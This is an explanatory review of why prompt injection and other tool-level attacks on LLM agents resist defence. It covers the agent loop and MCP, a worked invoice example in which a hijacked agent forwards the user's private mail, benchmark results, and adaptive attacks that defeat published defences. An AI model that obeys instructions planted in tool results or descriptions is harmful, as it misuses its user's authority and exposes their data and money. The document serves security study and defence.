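# Why tool-level attacks on LLM agents resist comprehensive defence: the architectural explanations

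## Tool-using agents and where they can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses actions, and ordinary code carries them out through tools, which are functions for jobs like searching a mailbox, running a command or moving money.

An agent chooses its next action partly based on text its tools return, so anyone who can write some of that text may be able to steer it. A tool-level attack reaches an agent through a tool's result, description or arguments and aims to make the agent misuse its tools. Filters and training have made these attacks rarer, but no defence stops all of them. Many researchers attribute this more to how developers build agents than to the weakness of any particular model.

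### The agent loop

A model generates its next words from the contents of its context window, a single long sequence of text. When a user gives an agent a task, the agent's program fills the window with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the user's request. The maker of each tool writes its description, which explains what the tool does and how to use it, and which comes with a schema listing the permitted arguments. The model reads these descriptions as part of the same text, not as separate configuration. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message, use up context and are billed like any other input.

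Then the cycle starts:

1. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and gives its arguments.
2. Code outside the model runs the tool.
3. The program appends the tool result, usually a string of text, to the conversation.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which emits another call or writes a final answer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model also doesn't see a tool's code. It sees the schema and description beforehand and the result afterwards, so it cannot inspect the tool to check whether the description is accurate. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the tool-use loop on its own servers, and the model may request several searches before the developer's program receives anything.

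Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, write the loop down compactly. Let $q$ be the user's request and $A$ the agent. The first tool call is $t_0 = A(q)$. The environment runs it and returns a result $o_0$, and from then on

$$t_i = A(o_{i-1}).$$

$A$ keeps its state between steps, so the user's request still has some influence later. But after the first step, every new input comes from the environment rather than the user.

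### What MCP adds

Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and data source. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting models to external tools and data sources, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large AI companies adopted it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation distinguishes the host, which is the AI application, from servers, which are programs that offer tools. The host runs one client per server. A client sends `tools/list` to get each tool's name, description and schema, and `tools/call` to run a tool. In July 2026 the maintainers reworked the messaging so that requests no longer depend on a session. Judging by the example in their announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the core of a call is still a tool name and some arguments.

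The host merges the tool lists from all connected servers into one registry and shows it to the model, although hosts with many servers can load tools on demand instead. In the design described on the Model Context Protocol site, the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the context it needs, so a weather server can't directly see the mail server's traffic. However, the weather tool's description can still appear in the same context window as the mail tool's, only a few lines away.

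The lists can also change while the agent is working. A server may notify the host that its tools have changed, and the host then refreshes the registry. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance on the standard, warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities without new approval.

MCP lets a server attach hints to a tool, for instance that it only reads and never writes. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers warned that a server can claim a tool is read-only and still delete the user's files, so clients must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. They added that, in practice, most clients trust any server that has been installed and draw no finer distinction. They also pointed out that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so risk depends on the whole session.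 For example, whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do.

### Three entry points

Tool results are the best-studied point of attack. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and classified the delivery methods. An attacker can put the instructions on a web page for a search to retrieve, email them to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, or trick a user into copying them into the conversation. None of these methods requires access to the victim's system.

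Tool description poisoning puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. The description normally enters the context before the agent has done anything, and it can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. In indirect injection, by contrast, a poisoned web page has no effect until the agent fetches it.

The remaining entry point is a tool's arguments, the values that the model passes to it. Attackers seldom write arguments directly. They either get the model to copy in a value they supplied or exploit a tool that handles its arguments carelessly. The NSA describes open-source agents that ran unsanitised arguments, which let attackers execute arbitrary commands through a legitimate interface.

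These attacks are different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse prompt injection with it. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison (2024)) defines prompt injection as an attack that works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into the model. The user is the attacker in a typical jailbreak, seeking something the model's makers have forbidden, but the victim in a tool-level attack. The action in a tool-level attack is usually one the agent would be right to perform if the user had asked for it, such as forwarding an email or paying a bill. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons recipes therefore doesn't teach it whether to forward an email.

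### The invoice

Suppose a user tells an agent, "pay the invoice Acme emailed me". The agent has four tools, for reading email, looking up contacts, sending email and sending payments. Three different attackers might interfere.

| Case | What the attacker writes | Where it enters | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An instruction, inside the invoice email, to forward other mail | Tool result | The user's private mail |
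| B | A false account number in the invoice email, and no instruction at all | Tool result, then the argument of the payment call | The money |
| C | An instruction to do something extra before any payment | Description of an unrelated installed tool | Whatever the extra step delivers |

The request closely resembles a banking task in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a standard benchmark for agents under attack. In that task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. *AgentDojo* pairs such tasks with attacker goals, one of which is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

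In cases A and B the attackers can only send the user an email, and in case C they can only publish a tool that the user installs. They cannot see the context window or alter the user's request, the system prompt, the model or the agent's code. Ji and colleagues assume an even weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the agent's architecture or which model it runs on. Such knowledge seems to help little. When Debenedetti and colleagues attacked an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a message that addressed "the model" and mentioned "the user", the attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Using the correct names of both raised the rate to 47.7%. Guessing either name wrong cut it to about 23%, so an attacker who does not know the names does better to use the generic terms.

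Threat models differ in which parts of the system they assume are trustworthy. Ji and colleagues, following earlier work on defences, trust everything the agent can access except what tools return, and they name tool descriptions and the agent's memory among the trusted parts. This is a reasonable way to isolate one problem, but it means that a defence could work perfectly under their assumptions and do nothing about case C.

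Case B poses a different problem because it contains no planted instructions for a detector to find. It is ordinary invoice fraud, which might also fool a human clerk. The agent follows only the user's instructions when it reads the invoice, finds an account number and pays. The contacts tool could help if the address book holds Acme's real bank details and the agent checks the invoice against them.

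Case A, run through the loop with no defence in place, goes like this when the attack succeeds:

1. The program places the system prompt, the four tool descriptions and the user's sentence in the context.
2. The model emits a call to the email-reading tool, with "Acme invoice" as the search term.
3. The program runs the search and appends the result, a single email. It contains an amount, an account number, a due date and one more paragraph, which asks for the user's recent mail to go to an outside address before the payment.
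4. The program sends the longer context back to the model. A model that disregarded the extra paragraph would emit the payment call now. This one emits a second email-reading call, for the recent mail.
5. The program appends those messages. The model emits a call to the email-sending tool, with the outside address as recipient and the messages as the body.
6. The program sends the email and appends a confirmation.
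7. The model emits the payment call with the right amount and the right account. The program pays Acme, and the model writes the user a short note confirming the payment.

The program runs without error, and the user sees a finished job. Every call is well formed, and the user did give the agent permission to send mail. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone without authority has tricked it into using its own.

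The attack needed several steps to succeed in a row. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) splits the chain into stages: the assistant retrieves the email, the email gets past any defence, the assistant calls a tool, and the call has the destination and content that the attacker wanted. The paper applies these stages to about 460,000 attempts in the data Microsoft released from LLMail-Inject, a public challenge in which contestants attacked a defended email assistant. The assistant retrieved nearly all of the emails, and roughly half got past the defences. Only 0.72% completed the whole chain, but that is still about 3,300 successful attacks, and an attacker can easily send more emails.

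### From a name to a benchmark

A Twitter user coined the term "prompt injection" in May 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison popularised the term that September. In most early examples, someone typed instructions into a chatbot or a simple application to make it ignore its original ones. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection, in which the attacker is not part of the conversation, against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and against code-completion engines. They also anticipated many of the attacks that agents have since made practical, including injected text that spreads like a worm from one email assistant to the next.

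A year later, in March 2024, Zhan and colleagues published *InjecAgent* (2024), which measured how often attacks succeeded against 30 agents. According to the summary in Hashmi and colleagues, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against a GPT-4 agent using ReAct, a prompting style that alternates reasoning with actions, and 47% of the time when the researchers reinforced the attacker's instruction with an extra prompt. The researchers simplified the test by giving the model a single poisoned tool result and observing what it did next, so the model never had to plan the steps that would lead it to the poisoned text.

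AgentDojo followed in June 2024 and ran the whole agent loop. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated environments (an office workspace, the chat application Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for them. They paired every task with every goal in the same environment, which gave 240 security cases for the workspace, 105 for Slack, 140 for travel and 144 for banking, or 629 in total. Ordinary code then checks the state of the environment, for example whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using another LLM as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

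The benchmark yields three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which the agent takes the action the attacker intended. In 2024 every model completed less than 66% of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in under 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Those scores are out of date, but the benchmark is still in use and has grown to over 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

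AgentDojo's attacker goals are all instructions, and its standard attacks plant them in tool results, which is case A. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the entry point matters by giving agents in AgentDojo an extra tool that the attacker controls. It puts the same text, byte for byte, in either the tool's result or its description, and runs both versions on 13 models. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time when the text was in the result and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the result and 6.8% for the description. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 ranked in a different order depending on where the text was placed.

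A few models account for most of the gap. For the median model, testing only results understated the worse of the two rates by just 1.4 percentage points. Still, someone who chose Gemini-3-Flash for its score in case A would have found that it did much worse in case C. Neither version of the experiment covers case B, which has no instruction that could be moved from one place to the other.

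## What a comprehensive defence means, and how agents score

A developer who calls an agent safe from tool-level attacks could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the attacks in some test rarely succeed. A stronger claim is that an attacker who knows the defence and keeps revising the attack will still fail. The strongest is that nothing an attacker writes can ever make the agent take a forbidden action. Most published scores support only the weakest claim, but readers often take them as evidence for the strongest.

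### Averages, adaptive attackers and guarantees

Let $x$ be a text that the attacker can put in front of the agent, and let $S(x)$ be the probability that the agent then does what the attacker wants. A low average attack rate means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[S(x)] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the collection of attacks in the test and $\varepsilon$ is some small number. Robustness to an adaptive attacker means that nobody with a stated budget of queries, computing power and knowledge can find an $x$ that makes $S(x)$ large. A guarantee means that $S(x) = 0$ for every $x$ the attacker is able to write.

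A defence is comprehensive only if it offers a guarantee, at least against a named list of forbidden actions. For case A of the invoice example, it might guarantee that no email goes to an address the user did not supply, whatever the invoice email contains. The choice of list matters, because this guarantee would not protect against the false account number in case B.

Testing can't establish a guarantee, because nobody can try every text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluation can at most fail to break the defence. A guarantee has to come from an argument about how the system works. Tests against a strong adaptive attacker are the best experimental substitute.

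An average is good enough for accidental errors. If an agent misreads one invoice in a thousand, the errors fall more or less at random and a company can budget for them. An attacker looks for text that works and sends it, rather than drawing at random from $D$. Cryptographers therefore define security against every attacker within some limit on computation, and they assume that the attacker knows the system's design.

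In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate per attempt was very different from the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of attempts, but contestants still hijacked it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The rules favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action to aim for, so neither figure estimates how often such attacks work in ordinary use.

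### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 1\%$, this comes to about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. If a better model cuts $p$ to 0.1%, the chance at 100 attempts drops below 10%, but the attacker can bring it back to 63% by sending 1,000 emails, ten times as many.

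Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a late-2025 Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% at ten and 99% at 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would stay at 5% however many attempts the attacker made. More generally, $1-(1-p)^n$ is concave in $p$, so variation between scenarios can only lower the average success rate relative to the formula's value at the average $p$.

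Attackers can also improve by learning from earlier attempts. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, had eight teams of two LLM agents attack a target model. Each team keeps notes on a shared whiteboard and can look up the best attempts so far, and the whole swarm may query the target up to 320 times. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the swarm succeeded in 13% of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% by the end. A constant success rate per query would have given about 26% by the end. With only 100 scenarios, some of the difference could be luck, but it suggests that later attempts were better than early ones.

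Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of them, those that had beaten Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. So the 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 no longer applies to an attacker who has found an email that works, and they can send it to everyone who uses that agent. Attackers can also develop attacks on one model and use them on another. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, although attacks that had beaten the weakest models almost never worked on Opus.

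Because of this reuse, the number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a model has. One template, in 63 slightly different versions, worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports the same problem in automated testing, where a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated.

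### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Until late 2025, researchers usually tested a defence with static attacks copied from earlier work, or with a generic optimisation method given little compute. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

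All their attacks repeat one loop: propose a text, score the result, select the promising candidates, and update the method. They ran this loop in four ways.

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal values to estimate which changes of wording would help. The team found these unreliable on language models and used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it when its texts do well against the defended system.
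- Search has one LLM rewrite the best earlier attempts while another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
- Human red-teaming took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The defences fall into four families. Prompting defences add text that reminds the model of its real task. Spotlighting marks part of the context with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step the user's task required, so a reminder of the user's task didn't help. The third prompting defence, RPO, targets jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning succeeded against it in 98% of cases,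 and the gradient method in 96%.

Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but a search-based attack reached 96%. StruQ failed every time when tested on whether an attacker could make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, also failed every time.

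Filtering defences place a separate detector beside the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, search attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office procedures, so a detector can't block them without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

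The fourth family relies on the attacker not knowing a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the suspect text, and treats failure to do so as a sign of injection. The team bypassed it in every case. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs, since those calls must have come from the tool results. Search-based attacks bypassed MELON 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew the design.

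The success rates depend heavily on the underlying model. The table gives results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios for two of the four models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
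| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so any defence would have scored perfectly on a static test. The search attack never reached 90% on that model, and some defences seem to have helped the model. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger budget would have closed the gap. Some defences also made the search take longer. The median successful search against GPT-5 Mini needed 58 queries with no defence and 110 with MELON.

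Human contestants did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together broke all of them and the search broke 69%. The best individual who tried them all broke 75%. In one contest task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON's average result was excellent, but a few contestants still got through.

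One objection is that these attackers saw more than a real one would. The search against the filters received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, while someone who emails a false invoice normally can't see what the agent does with it. This lack of feedback protects a private, custom-built agent better than a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy of the product and send the victim only the finished text.

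Nasr and colleagues left out plan-then-execute designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, injections against these designs were bound to fail. They add that the designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. Their results are therefore evidence about defences that rely on a model's judgement, whether the agent's own or a detector's. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) later set out a protocol for attacking the omitted designs.

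### Re-tests in 2026

Later experiments also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, though the gap was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful static attack on each had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. The gap on Llama 3.1 8B was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. The paper proposes its own defence, which creates some incentive to show that the others fail, but its figures are milder than those of Nasr and colleagues.

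*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of a model guarding secrets. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary application code that checked each reply before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, code can check a reply for a known secret much more easily than it can tell a wrong payment from a right one.

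*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between fixed attacks and attacks that adapt. The injections came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had visited. Replayed unchanged against seven models, they succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. An automated attacker then revised each injection in up to 64 attempts, and success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2. The attacker succeeded against all seven models on 28% of the tasks. Many of these attacks only corrupted the agent's answer. Tool-level attacks usually aim to change something, and attacks with that goal succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5, 28.52% against GPT-5.5 and at least 59% against each of the other five models.

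Commercial products also show this gap. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Claude Code's Auto Mode scored 0.00% in a commissioned test, but that a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

Measured attack success rates can also be too high. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when the scorer counted any use of the attacker's chosen tool, and 1.2% when it also checked the arguments. In the invoice example, a scorer that checked only the tool would count the legitimate payment to Acme as a successful theft.

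### Scores in late 2026

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is the widest comparison of current models. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits when agents look vulnerable. Its benchmark inserts attacks into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks are modelled on ones its researchers discovered, and the attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. Each case gets five attempts, and every model runs at medium reasoning effort.

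Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later addition, has the lowest rate at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 10.0% each. Grok 4.5 has the highest at 91.4%. The 95% error bars range from about 2 percentage points at the top of the table to about 7 in the middle. Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4 ± 2.2) is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (10.0 ± 4.2), but the error bars of the two Gemini 4 models overlap, as do those of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2.

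Other tests from the same months provide a check. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that also covers many model families, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average when an LLM judged the runs, and 15.4% when a fixed rule did. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), also from October, reports results by model for two kinds of goal, the usual fixed target and a "near-target" outcome that is close to the user's own task and merely incorrect. The table compares the paper's AgentDojo results with those of PromptArmor and the Google DeepMind swarm, for models that appear in at least two of the three.

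| Model | *On Task, Off Track*, fixed target, 3 attempts | *On Task, Off Track*, near-target, 3 attempts | PromptArmor, 5 attempts | Kurakin and colleagues, 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4.3% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | – | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 22.4% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 31.4% | 95% |
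| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 33.3% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 37.1% | 99% |

The columns measure different things, so only the order of the models within each is worth comparing. These orders largely agree if we exclude the fixed-target column, where the models are too close together to rank. This suggests that PromptArmor's ranking reflects real differences between models, even if its absolute rates are unreliable.

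Prompt injection looks nearly solved in the fixed-target column but not in the near-target column, though both cover the same models and number of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rises from 2.3% to 32.4%, but is only 5.7% when the near-target outcome is harmful rather than merely incorrect. Models apparently resist many attacks because they recognise the requested action as harmful. This helps less when the action looks routine, as in case B, where an invoice has the wrong account number.

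Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals for their swarm so that they could measure whether a model follows instructions in a tool result separately from its ability to detect dangerous actions. They also switched off the defences that surround Gemini in Google's products. Their 13% is therefore not the rate at which Gemini users would lose money. In a smaller trial on AgentDojo with those defences on, a similar attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

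Laboratories' own figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, measured on known attacks, with the 31.5% hijacking rate per attempt that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker.

### Progress and its limits

Models have improved a great deal since AgentDojo's first results, when static attacks succeeded against the best agents in just under 25% of cases. In October 2026, fixed-target attacks succeeded within three attempts in less than 6% of cases on every model that *On Task, Off Track* tested, including open-weight ones. Laboratories also report gains between generations. In a Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have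 solved browser based prompt injection*. In PromptArmor's results, the attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra is less than a quarter of that for GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models aren't always safer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 50.0%, did worse than Kimi K3.

These gains are useful because they stop careless attackers and make careful ones work harder. But no model in PromptArmor's table reached zero, and a zero would have applied only to the attacks tested. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem.

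Attackers also improve when models do. Kurakin and colleagues ran their swarm against Gemini 4 Argon, using four Gemini models in turn as the attacker and allowing 150 queries per scenario. Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash broke the target in none of the 100 scenarios, while Gemini 4 Argon, attacking the same model as itself, succeeded in 13.

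## The first explanation: instructions and data share one stream

A common explanation for why no model has become immune is that a language model receives its instructions and the attacker's text through the same channel, with nothing built in to keep them apart. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's program joins trusted text, such as the user's request, and untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words).
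2. Nothing in the model's structure forces it to treat the two differently.
3. The model computes its next action from the whole sequence.
4. So untrusted text can affect the agent's actions.

Premise 1 describes how developers build agents, and premise 3 describes what makes them useful, since an agent couldn't pay the invoice if its actions didn't depend on the invoice's contents.

Premise 2 needs more defence, because developers do label text. Chat models use role tags, special tokens that show whether the developer, the user or a tool supplied a passage. But the model processes these tags as input, just like the text they label. It turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a mechanism called attention then lets each position in the sequence draw on others. According to *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026), the score that sets how much one position draws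 on another depends only on the content at the two positions, with no separate term for where the text came from. The model has to learn in training what the tags mean and how much they matter.

Models seem to learn this distinction badly, and to represent text that sounds like a user as user text, whatever its tag. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal state. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. They then put tool tags around real user messages and ran them through four open models. On average, the classifier gave a 76% to 88% probability that the text came from a user, and no more than 20% that it came from a tool.

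Ye and colleagues also tried 1,000 times to get an agent to upload a private file, varying the text around a fixed command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may follow tags more reliably.

The shared stream lets untrusted text affect an agent's actions, but it doesn't follow that an attacker can choose them. That also requires the model's learned way of telling instructions from data to have gaps that attackers can find. Adaptive attacks have supplied plenty of evidence that it does, but this is an empirical claim and could become less true as models improve. The shared stream explains why an agent's security depends on learned behaviour.

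### SQL injection and buffer overflows

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. SQL injection works because a website pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command. With parameterised queries, the program instead sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the input separately. The database works out the command's structure before it fills in the placeholder, so the input can't change that structure.

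*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two attacks can mislead engineers. Suppose a recruiter asks an LLM to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in one telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has no equivalent of the parameterised query that would block SQL injection, because an LLM only predicts the "next token" and doesn't separate instructions from data. Labelling the data, training the model and scanning for attacks are all attempts to add that separation. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and advises them to treat the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy and limit the damage it can do.

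Another difference is that SQL's grammar settles what counts as a command, and a database can store a customer's name without understanding it. In English, whether a sentence is an instruction depends on who says it to whom. "Please pay by Friday" in an invoice is both a request from Acme and a fact about the due date. If the user has asked the agent to pay, the agent should probably act on it. Even if the sentence were perfectly labelled with its source, the agent couldn't tell from the label alone what to do with it.

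Buffer overflows are a closer match in one respect, since computers also keep programs and data in the same memory. An attacker sends more data than a program has room for, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the computer may run it as code. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces the response. A US Air Force study described the risk in 1972. In 1998 StackGuard introduced "canaries", values placed in memory so that an overflow would visibly corrupt them. Operating systems began to randomise where programs sit in memory, and in 2003 AMD introduced processors that could mark regions of memory as non-executable. Attackers found ways around each of these defences: they used memory leaks to learn canaries and addresses, and when they could no longer run their own code, they strung together pieces of the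 program's existing code. Programming languages such as Rust and Java eliminate this kind of bug, but a great deal of older code remains in use.

That took about three decades, and prompt injection has had a name only since 2022. Non-executable memory also had an advantage that LLMs lack, because the processor checks a marker stored apart from the data and blocks execution whatever the data contains.

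### Measuring separation

To find out how well models keep instructions and data apart, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, first had to define what that means. Let $g(s,d)$ be the model's distribution of outputs when it receives an instruction $s$ and some data $d$. Take a further instruction $x$, called the probe, and add it either to the data or to the instruction. The separation score is

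$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how much two distributions differ and the average runs over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model that merely joined its two inputs end to end would score zero, because it would see the same text either way.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the practical score relies on probes whose answers are easy to recognise. In one case the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and a probe inside the paragraph asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question instead of treating it as part of the paragraph. Among the probes the model answers when they are in the instructions, the score is the share it doesn't answer when they are in the data. A second figure, utility,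 is how often the model answers probes placed in the instructions.

The team built 9,160 such cases and tested nine models from 2023 and 2024. Untreated, their separation scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%.

| Models and treatment | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, untreated | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Seven open models, best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Seven open models, machine-optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
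| Seven open models, fine-tuned | 95.5% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4, untreated | 20.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4, best hand-written prompt | 95.3% | 96.6% |

The untreated scores somewhat understate how well the models separate instructions from data. The researchers put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message, but developers train chat models to do what users ask. Fine-tuning gave excellent separation on the open models but reduced their utility by about a quarter. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they were better able to do both tasks at once.

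GPT-4 is the difficult case for the shared-stream explanation. A new prompt moved it from one of the worst scores to nearly the best without any change to its architecture, and its utility also rose. GPT-4 had helped to write the test cases, which may have given it an advantage, and it still followed hundreds of probes that it should have ignored. But the result suggests that the architecture leaves a lot of room for better separation on average. The probes were also harmless, unoptimised questions, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a determined attacker.

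### The inseparability theorem

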